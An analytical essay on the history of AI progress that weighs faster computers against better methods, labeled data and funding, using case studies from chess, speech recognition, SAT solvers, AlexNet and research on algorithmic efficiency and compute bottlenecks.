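Ken Thompson's experiments make the causal explanation more convincing for chess because he deliberately varied the depth of search. For Go, the lower share fits the game's larger number of moves, which makes brute-force search much less effective. McCarthy wrote in 1974 that a successful Go program would certainly need to divide a position into subproblems and combine the results. Go did require more than the kind of search that worked in chess, though not the exact method he described.

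### Speech recognition and machine vision

Speech recognition had a much worse start. The survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes its progress as very disappointing despite great economic incentives. DARPA returned to the field in the 1980s, and speech recognition became the exception to the disappointing results of the agency's Strategic Computing program.

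The successful systems relied increasingly on statistics. Many used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of states that the computer cannot observe directly, such as parts of words. The model has one set of probabilities for moving from each state to the next and another for the sounds each state produces. A training program estimates these probabilities from recorded speech. To recognize a sentence, the computer finds the series of states most likely to have produced the sounds.

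If a speech recognition program divides three seconds of speech into 300 slices and each slice has 100 possible states, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of states, a combinatorial explosion that no computer could search one by one. But the program can go through the slices in order and keep only the best sequence leading to each state, because a worse sequence leading to the same state can never become the better one. For each slice it compares 100 sequences for each of 100 states, which makes about 3 million comparisons in total. This method made the search possible on an ordinary computer, and faster machines then made larger vocabularies practical.

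Moravec describes Sphinx II, a speech recognition system that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, and it could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker. The group trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. Sphinx II had about a hundred times the computing power of a typical AI program of the 1980s. But it also had better statistical methods, far more data and a sponsor that had returned to the field, so its success doesn't show how much the hardware alone contributed.

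One of Sutton's examples was a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods that needed more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If that is right, more computation was already an advantage when most AI researchers had access to only about 1 MIPS.

Moravec estimated the computing speed that different machine vision tasks required. About 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, and 10 MIPS to follow complicated patches of gray, as early self-driving vans did. Following a road took about 100 MIPS, which Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle, Navlab, had when it made long trips in the 1990s. DARPA had given up its own autonomous vehicle in 1987, but the Navlab work it had funded became an important foundation for later vehicles.

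The delay between DARPA's failure and Navlab's long trips is what one would expect if the earlier computers had been too slow. It gives some support to Strategic Computing's assumption that existing methods would become useful as hardware improved, at least for driving on roads. But Navlab's programs also changed during those years, as extra computing power made a different kind of program practical. Moravec observed that hand-written programs worked best at 1 MIPS, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parts that a learning procedure could set them better than a programmer. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way. Good ones appeared at about 10 MIPS with hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and programs that could learn new typefaces followed at about 100 MIPS.

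### Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems needed little computing power. A shared computer of the 1970s could run a program like MYCIN, which had about 500 rules. Edward Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a skilled professional. If he had been right, AI could have become useful in many occupations on existing machines, and the boom of the 1980s would have led to lasting success.

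The market for expert systems collapsed because their rules were too expensive to maintain. This is good evidence that money could not guarantee progress, but weaker evidence about the effect of computing power. Most of the money went on salaries, software and workstations that were about as fast as other AI computers. Nobody showed that a typical expert system still performed badly with a thousand times the usual computing power.

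Cyc is a better test, because Doug Lenat wanted its store of everyday knowledge to overcome the narrowness of expert systems. According to Communications of the ACM, its results were disappointing partly because it is impossible to develop a single consistent knowledge base. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, more than 60,000 times as many as XCON had at first, and a private company still develops it. Lenat had also hoped that the program would take over its own learning, but it did not.

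Faster computers probably would not have rescued the plan behind Cyc. People would still have had to write the rules and make them agree with each other, and more rules would have given the program more combinations to search. McCarthy's explanation fits Cyc well, because the program had a huge supply of knowledge but no fully satisfactory way of representing it. In 1974 he had identified how to represent knowledge in a computer as a central problem for AI, and said that most researchers wanted more progress on it before they tried to make programs acquire knowledge automatically.

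A supporter of Moravec could reply that Lenat needed so many people because computers were too weak to learn the same things from examples. In 1983, hiring staff to write rules may have been the only practical way to give a program broad knowledge. Hooker's argument leads to the same suspicion, since symbolic programs with hand-written rules suited the machines of the time and their popularity does not prove they were the best approach to AI. Cyc's failure to meet its main goal counts against spending money on hand-written knowledge, but it does not show what a learning program could have done with the same money and much better hardware.

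### Which fields could faster computers help?

Hanson objected that Moravec took his examples from fields where researchers already expected computing power, rather than knowledge, to be the limit, which is a serious problem for the comparison. If those researchers were right, faster machines would have helped chess but not expert systems, whether or not AI in general was short of computing power. The objection also applies to Sutton, whose main examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

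Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell, Simon and their followers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most everyday intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether the collection of those terabytes would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that bigger systems would require far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had attempted. He thereby conceded part of Hanson's point, because faster computers do not supply the data.

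Later developments have weakened Hanson's objection. Language and everyday knowledge were prime examples of problems where programs seemed to be held back by how little they knew. The programs that now handle these problems best acquired most of their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which takes a great deal of computing power. The researchers Hanson described were right that their programs knew too little, but probably wrong to conclude that computing power was a minor concern. Even so, none of them could have bought enough computing power to train a program on this much text.

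Comparisons between fields also have to allow for differences in talent. Moravec noted that the prestige of chess attracted skilled programmers and machine designers as well as computers. Checkers had much less prestige, but in 1958 IBM had programs for both games on the same model of computer, the 704. The chess program "played atrociously", while Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how to score positions, could beat a state champion. Since the machines were equally fast, the difference must have come from the games and the programs. The example shows that a machine's speed is a poor guide to results when the tasks differ. It does not show that Samuel's methods were better, because checkers is simpler than chess.

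Chess also had a clear score. A programmer could try a change, have the program play some games, and keep the change if it won more often. Designers of expert systems had no equally simple test of whether a program understood more about the world. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that SHRDLU's impressive dialogue made it seem to have achieved far more than it had. Chess may therefore appear to have advanced faster than the rest of AI partly because its progress was easier to measure.

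The reasoning side of AI, where researchers were most inclined to think that existing computers were good enough, produced at least one striking success. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The same run would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS, and few researchers would have reserved a machine for that long without knowing whether it would produce a proof.

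## What do old methods achieve on new machines, and new methods on old ones?

Better methods often improve results even on old computers, but they usually help more on fast ones. The evidence comes from running old programs on modern machines and modern programs on old ones, real or simulated. These experiments separate the effects of machines from those of methods much better than comparing two fields does, though not completely, because researchers needed fast computers to develop many of the modern methods.

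### A digit-reading network from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. They used backpropagation, the standard training procedure, which works backwards from the network's errors to determine how to adjust each connection. The network had 9,760 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the trained network misread 5 percent of the test digits.

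Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times as fast as in 1989. The faster hardware hardly improved its accuracy. The rebuilt network misread 4.1 percent of the test digits, and the small difference from the 1989 result means little because Karpathy could not obtain the original images and used shrunken digits from a similar collection.

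Karpathy then kept the small dataset and added newer techniques one after another.

| Version, with each change added to those above | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original methods | 82 |
| A newer way of scoring the network's answers | 87 |
| A newer training procedure | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler type of unit | 32 |

The largest gains came from preventing overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. After the change in scoring, the network made no errors on the training images but still misread 87 test digits. Shifting the images made memorizing harder by giving the network more varied examples, as did dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

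The final version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Someone with the right ideas could therefore have cut the errors by about 60 percent without a better computer. Finding those ideas would have been much harder, because a workstation could complete only about 30 such runs a year. Karpathy already knew which techniques to try, and he checked each change against the same test digits, so his final result may slightly overstate the improvement.

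He soon ran out of improvements. A miniature version of a more recent network design did no better, and many other modern techniques matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that going much further in 1989 would have taken a bigger computer.

More data also helped, as training on 50,000 images cut the errors from 82 to 54 with the original methods, and to 24 when the newer techniques were added. But in Karpathy's larger training run, the network processed about 5 million images, counting repeats, compared with 168,000 in the original. That would have taken the Sun workstation about three months at the original speed. A researcher in 1989 could have managed with fewer repeats, but would still have needed more computing power for a larger dataset.

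### Modern chess programs on 1990s computers

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by hippke on the forum LessWrong, gives evidence that chess programmers found better ideas that would have worked well on ordinary computers of the 1990s. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the available programs use them badly.

The experiment used Stockfish 8, a leading chess program that did not rely on a neural network. hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine and matching those limits to the speeds of old processors. The limited program played thousands of games against faster versions of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100-MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate,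 a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

A year later, hippke replaced the MIPS estimates with measured chess speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This moved the date when modern software could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer to about 1997. Actual home computer programs reached it around 2006, so the gap shrank from about 15 years to about 10. The dates are still rough, since hippke said that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. Memory is also a problem, because Stockfish had used 1 GB, which hippke said in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* was almost unheard of on a 486.

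The same measurements give a rough idea of what a cheap computer could have done in 1989. An Intel 386 of that year examined about 1,000 positions per second, or 22,500 in the 22.5 seconds the test allowed per move. Interpolating between hippke's results gives a rating of about 2,550, within the range of human grandmasters. Belle had become a chess master in 1983 by examining at least 160,000 positions per second. Ratings from different periods and lists are not strictly comparable, and a 386 would have had far less memory than the test assumed. Even so, a better program seems to have improved play more than a hundredfold increase in speed did.

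The opposite experiment, running an old program on a new computer, proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against modern Stockfish, so hippke couldn't tell how far behind it was. Comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish worked better. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, while processors costing less than $1,000 had become only about eight times as fast.

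Giving the 2013 version eight times the computing power closed between 30 and 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on which rating list hippke used. The tests covered only very fast games, so the result may not hold in slower ones. Neil Thompson and his colleagues attributed 88 percent of the variation in chess performance to computing power, but their figure covers a different period and measures something different.

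In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished improvements that make a program better on any machine from those that only adapt it to faster machines. Running a new program on an old computer measures the first kind. Running an old program on a new computer measures both kinds together, because the new program it is compared with is adapted to the faster machine. Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had gained by using more computing power than was available in the earlier period.

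Stockfish would have been difficult to develop on an old computer, because its developers test changes by having it play thousands of fast games. A programmer with one 486 could not have done this. Neural chess and Go programs depend even more on modern machines. One commenter thought it implausible that anyone could train a leading program of this kind on hardware from 20 years earlier, although an old computer might be able to run the finished program. The chess experiments show that much better programs for old computers were possible, but not that researchers of the time could have found them.

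### Logic programs on old and new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three older and three newer SAT solvers on real computers from 1999 and 2019. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. The number of combinations doubles with each additional variable, a good example of the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill. Each solver had up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

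| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the newer solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, and the older solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that methods had contributed at least as much as hardware. The table also shows that each improvement helped more when combined with the other. The new computer added 27 problems to the older solvers' average and 97 to the newer solvers'. The newer methods added 41 problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one.

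The choice of problems may have favored the newer solvers, because most of the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. However, the researchers avoided sets that the old solvers or the old computer could not have handled. The old computer also had a lot of memory for 1999 (1.5 GB).

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that gains from better methods in chess, Go, SAT solving and several other kinds of computation were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. She considered this estimate optimistic because people tend to measure progress in fields where it is fast.

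### A transformer on a PDP-11

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. For each item in a sequence, such as a word, it calculates how much attention to give every other item. In *ATTN/11* (2026), a programmer known as dbrll trained a tiny transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation.

The network had 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Training took 5.5 minutes, after which the network got all ten printed test sequences right. An earlier version written in Fortran would have needed an estimated 6.5 hours. dbrll made training about 70 times as fast by tuning how quickly different parts of the network learned, replacing decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and rewriting the program in the machine's low-level language. The new program fitted into 32 KB of memory.

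The machine itself could have trained a transformer in the 1970s, but it is hard to see why anyone would have continued with the idea. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out that reversing a list of digits is trivial for an ordinary program. Training a transformer to do it would have taken hours of expensive shared computer time. dbrll also had advantages over a 1970s programmer, including modern software for testing the design, help from AI tools and, above all, the knowledge that transformers work.

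The task suited the design unusually well because the network only had to learn which position to copy each digit from. Models that write fluent text have billions of parameters. The experiment shows that the method can run on an old computer, but not how well the computer could have handled language.

### Neural networks and graphics cards

Neural networks are the most important historical case, because researchers had many of the main ideas long before they had enough computing power to use them fully. Backpropagation was in use by the late 1980s, and LeCun's digit reader was already a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, claims that his group in Munich published many of the ideas behind the later revolution in 1990 and 1991. He has campaigned for more credit for this work, but even if others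 deserve part of the credit, the ideas were old by 2012.

Available hardware had always shaped neural network research. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) calls the field's history "inextricable from hardware". The slides describe Rosenblatt's perceptron, which stored its connection strengths in motor-driven electrical controls, and another early machine that used electrochemical devices.

Graphics cards made much larger neural networks practical. A card draws a scene by doing similar calculations for millions of pixels, so it has many simple processors that work at the same time. These processors can also share the work of training a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that a graphics card could train large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary two-core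 processor, reducing the time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a convolutional network with about 60 million parameters, on two consumer graphics cards in five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, AlexNet's top five predictions missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The result was a breakthrough in computer vision that helped lead to current AI systems.

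AlexNet differed from LeCun's 1989 network in its methods as well as its hardware. It used dropout, shifted copies of the training images and a simpler type of unit, all of which Karpathy later added to LeCun's network. These techniques reduced errors in both networks, but only AlexNet, the larger one, could learn to recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

### What the same computing power would have cost

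AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. Training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations by common estimates, so finishing in six days required about a trillion operations per second. That rate can be used to estimate roughly what equal computing power cost in earlier years.

By 1990, a personal computer that ran at 1 MIPS cost about $1,000. If each instruction could do one operation on decimal numbers, which is generous, the job would have needed a million of these computers. For 2000, the lower estimate in the table uses Moravec's figure that computing power per dollar doubled every year in the 1990s. The higher estimate uses hippke's measurements of cheap processors, which became 127 times as fast at chess between 1989 and 1999.

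| Year | Computers needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 million personal computers | $1 billion |
| 2000 | 1,000 to 8,000 personal computers | $1 million to $8 million |
| 2012 | Two graphics cards in one computer | $1,000 for the cards |

These figures leave out electricity, staff and the equipment to connect the computers, so the older systems would have cost more. They also cover only enough computing power for one training run at a time, but designing AlexNet took many trials.

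No plausible increase in AI funding could have paid for this in 1990. Even the $500 million reported for Cyc would have bought only half the computers, and a laboratory with $1 million would have needed about 16 years for one run. By 2000, a large research grant could have covered the cost, and a laboratory with $100,000 could have done a run in about two months at the lower estimate. Funding could therefore have helped this kind of research much more around 2000 than in 1990.

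By 2012, the wider chip market had ended the shortage of computing power for networks of this size. Video game players paid for the repeated redesign of graphics cards, just as engineers and scientists had paid for the workstations that overtook Lisp machines. Graphics card makers had millions of customers, so AI researchers hardly affected the price.

Research money still paid for the people who learned to use graphics cards. In the early years, they needed to understand in detail how the chips worked, though later software made most of this knowledge unnecessary. But a laboratory that could afford a personal computer in 2010 could usually afford a graphics card too, so a lack of money for hardware cannot explain why so few researchers were training large networks at that time.

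### Labeled data as a second bottleneck

AlexNet also needed 1.2 million photographs labeled with the objects in them. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected these for ImageNet by searching the web and paying online workers to check the results. Nobody could have done this in 1990, when there was no public web. The photographs would also have been hard to store. At 256 by 256 pixels in color, they take up about 236 billion bytes uncompressed, enough to fill more than 2,000 disks of 100 million bytes, a good size for a personal computer at the time.

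By 2000, a well-funded project could probably have collected the data. If three people each spent ten seconds on every picture, checking 1.2 million would take 10,000 hours, or about five person-years. Checking pictures that were then rejected might have multiplied the work several times, but the total would still have been far less than the 2,000 person-years Doug Lenat expected to spend on Cyc's first body of knowledge. Computer vision researchers lacked a large labeled collection partly because few of them thought building one was worth the effort.

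The shortage of data also makes it harder to judge how much the shortage of computing power mattered, because extra computing power would not have supplied the missing data. In an online discussion around a comment by rahen, one participant argued that old workstations were powerful enough for useful neural networks and that researchers had lacked the right way of thinking and the datasets. Another replied with a passage from a paper on LeNet-5, LeCun's larger digit-reading network of the 1990s. According to the passage, such a network would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and more data than existed, so nobody considered it.

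*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that combined older and newer language model designs with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets accounted for most of the improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. But some of the best recent datasets are good because another trained program picked out the most useful text, so better data can be partly a product of more computing power.

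### Ideas that pay off only on large machines

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computing, has been fast since 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, a widely used estimate of the gain from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold. If these gains were available at any scale, researchers in the lean decades could have made up for weak computers with better methods.

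In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that how much language models gain from new methods depends heavily on the models' size. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computing. Together, all those tested, including the switch from an older design to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total efficiency gain for small models was below 100 times.

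The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for errors in predicting text. They assumed that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. For a training compute of *C* FLOP, they found:

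- **Transformer:** loss − 1.9 = 86.2 ÷ *C* to the power 0.093
- **LSTM:** loss − 1.9 = 39.7 ÷ *C* to the power 0.067

The transformer's larger exponent means that it improves faster as computing grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM trained with compute *C* uses about *C*^0.28 / 4,200 times as much compute as a transformer needs to reach the same loss.

| LSTM's training compute | Computing needed by the LSTM relative to the transformer |
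|---|---|
| 10¹¹ FLOP | 0.3 times |
| 10¹³ FLOP | 1 time |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 times |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 49 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 340 times |

According to these formulas, the older design performs better below about 10¹³ FLOP. A 1-MIPS computer would need almost four months for that many operations, even at one operation per instruction. Learning systems in 1990 typically used about 10¹¹ FLOP, so a researcher who had invented the transformer then might have abandoned it after finding that it did worse than a simpler network.

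The lower rows of the table are only illustrative, because the researchers fitted their formulas to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP or more. The PDP-11 experiment also shows that a tiny transformer can do well on a task that suits it. But Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results, warning that an important method can look unimpressive at small scale and that some methods might even reduce performance there but improve it on larger machines.

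This complicates McCarthy's view that AI was short of ideas rather than computing power. A researcher could have had the right idea, tested it properly and rejected it because it looked useless on the computers of the time.

The figures for large models are much less certain than those for small ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023, which used far more computing than their experiments, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attributed 88 percent of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with size, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier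 version of their results, which gave 6,930-fold. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might have improved faster with more careful tuning.

Work published in 2026 has mostly accepted the main finding. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats it as an advantage that grows with a developer's computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a different approach and reaches a compatible result. It attributes progress among leading language models mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the usual estimates of training efficiency are misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data, or a few changes that work best at large scale, may have produced most of the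 gains, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence conclusive and argues that even a sudden, large improvement in methods would therefore not bring arbitrarily large advances until developers had enough computing power to use them.

The finding may not apply fully to the lean decades. Gundlach and colleagues studied methods from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so developers had good reason to prefer methods that worked well on large machines. If computing power had stayed limited, researchers might have developed better methods for small machines.

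Modern chess programs and SAT solvers do much better than their predecessors, even on old computers. Researchers who spent decades at about 1 MIPS had good reason to look for methods that work on slow machines, and some of their programs worked well. But a method that suits a slow machine may gain little from a faster one. Grasp, the oldest of the SAT solvers, solved only three more problems on a computer built twenty years later.

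## How much earlier would progress have come with steady funding?

Steady funding would probably have given AI researchers faster computers only a few years sooner. Even ten times as much money would have gained them about 3 to 7 years, and the field as a whole probably lost less than nine tenths of its funding in either winter. AI also lost people and experience during the winters. The resulting delay is harder to estimate in years, but it may have been longer than the delay from slower computers.

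### Turning money into time

A laboratory can get a faster computer by spending more or by waiting for prices to fall. If computing power per dollar doubles every *T* years, a laboratory with *k* times the budget can buy at once a machine that it would otherwise have waited log₂(*k*) doublings to afford:

**years gained = *T* × log₂(*k*)**

The table uses the doubling times that Moravec gives for each period.

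| Budget | Until 1980 (*T* = 2) | 1980s (*T* = 1.5) | 1990s (*T* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 times as large | 6.6 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times as large | 13.3 years | 10 years | 6.6 years |

By the same figures, halving a laboratory's equipment budget set it back two years in the 1970s but only one year in the 1990s.

The formula assumes that computing power is the only bottleneck. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, doubted this in his comment on Moravec's article in the exchange with Hanson. He pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but not much had come of it.

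All the extra money also has to go into faster machines, and ten times the money has to buy ten times the speed. If a laboratory hires more people and gives them the same computers, as many did in the 1980s, no program gets more computing power. Finally, AI researchers have to buy too few chips to affect the price. That was a safe assumption before about 2010, when other customers paid for most improvements in hardware.

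A temporary funding cut does little lasting damage to a field's computing power. Suppose sponsors had halved their spending on AI computers from 1974 to 1980 and then restored it, while computing power per dollar kept doubling every two years. By 1980 the field would have bought about 44 percent less computing power in total than with steady funding, which would have put it 20 months behind. But it would have bought far more computing power in the 1980s than it had missed during the cut, so by 1990 the delay would have shrunk to about two weeks.

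Extra money also did little to close very large gaps. Moravec estimated that computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million, or about 27 doublings. A tenfold budget would have covered about three of those doublings. In the 1960s, automatic translation, the management of nuclear war and the management of the Soviet economy attracted funding on a national scale. Moravec wrote that the shortage of computing power was too great for even this investment to overcome.

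Extra funding could help more when a goal was already close. The computing power used to train AlexNet in 2012 cost roughly $1,000 that year. It would have cost $1 million to $8 million in 2000, so the price halved about once a year. A laboratory with ten times the money could have afforded it in 2008 or 2009, but would still have needed the labeled photographs used for training.

### Fewer researchers with faster computers

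Sponsors could also have given each researcher more computing power by supporting fewer researchers, as in Moravec's 1998 model. The model starts with 1,000 researchers who have one workstation each and reach human-level AI in year 20 as the price of computing power halves every year. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a fully supported workstation.

In three other scenarios, Moravec dismissed some of the researchers, gave their computers to the rest, and left the saved salaries unspent. With only 10 researchers left, the yearly cost would fall from $200 million to $101 million. The last column shows what would happen if the saved salaries were also spent on computers.

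| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year of success, according to Moravec | Year if the saved salaries also buy computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 | 12.4 |

The salaries can add at most one year. They make up half of the original budget, so even if every dollar went into computers, the computing money would only double. (Without them, the formula gives year 13.4 for the 10 researchers, which Moravec evidently rounded up.)

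These dates assume that the smaller groups could make every necessary discovery in the time left, but 10 people would have few chances at a discovery, or what Moravec called "lottery tickets". They would also be using rare $10 million supercomputers, with worse software and lower reliability than standard computers. Even if they succeeded in year 14, the rest of the world might wait several more years to benefit, because few applications would be worth $10 million a year.

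IBM's work on speech recognition shows how long that wait could be. *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a system that IBM had working by 1984. It could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. If a night is ten hours and a sentence takes four seconds to say, the system was 9,000 times too slow for conversation, a gap of about 13 doublings in speed. Usable transcription of continuous speech reached home computers at the end of the 1990s, some 15 years later. IBM's wealth let its researchers find out early that the method worked, but customers still had to wait for cheaper computers.

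David Villa, another participant in the 1998 exchange, suggested spending $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that the project would need at least hundreds of millions, because somebody would have to keep the machine running and supplied with work. He preferred to wait for computers to improve rather than campaign for a crash program that "might, possibly, bring it a few years sooner".

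### Could researchers make up for missing computers?

Hanson said that Moravec's model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers can carry out on given machines. With that formula, the number of trials AI required, and the rate of hardware improvement, one could work out the best research plan. Hanson showed why this mattered with an absurd case in which adding workers never made each of them less productive. The best plan would then be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

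Moravec estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures, and argued that engineers had already covered much of the same ground. This upper limit is too loose to determine whether a field needs 100 researchers or 100,000.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for weak computers, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is well below 1, each input is of little use without the other. A common production function, with *K* for computing power, *L* for research labor and equal weight on both, is:

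**research output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity**

For an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress faster and faster without more chips. They estimated the elasticity from how much more computing per employee a company uses as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to computing prices should lead to 2 percent more computing per employee.

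They got two contradictory answers. When they measured research computing directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and computers could replace each other easily. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, which became more expensive as the models grew, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

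The table shows what a few elasticities would imply for a field with ten times the computing power but the same number of researchers.

| Elasticity | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |

The equal weights are arbitrary. If researchers in the 1970s were already short of computing power, it should get more weight, and all of these increases except the first would be larger.

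None of these results can raise the years gained above the figure from the simple formula. With ten times the computing money in the 1970s, researchers would have had machines 6.6 years before falling prices brought them within their actual budgets. At best, they would have worked at the pace they otherwise would have reached 6.6 years later. They would have gained less if they were held up mainly by a lack of people or ideas.

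Extra money for researchers has no such limit, because people do not become cheaper every year. Twice as many researchers could in principle do 30 years' work in 15. In practice they would take longer, because they would have to share the available computers and would sometimes duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" term, which makes progress less than double when research effort doubles.

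### How reliable are the estimates?

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to guess many of the figures. Their staff numbers include people who did no research. They also had no consistent record of research computing, so they assumed that every company used one third as much computing power for research as for training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments the same at every company in every year, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

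The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell whether researchers can easily replace computers. They still describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that large experiments are essential. Over the previous decade, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments at nearly full size. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, improvements in methods should have slowed, but they did not. Researchers might instead be learning from smaller experiments.

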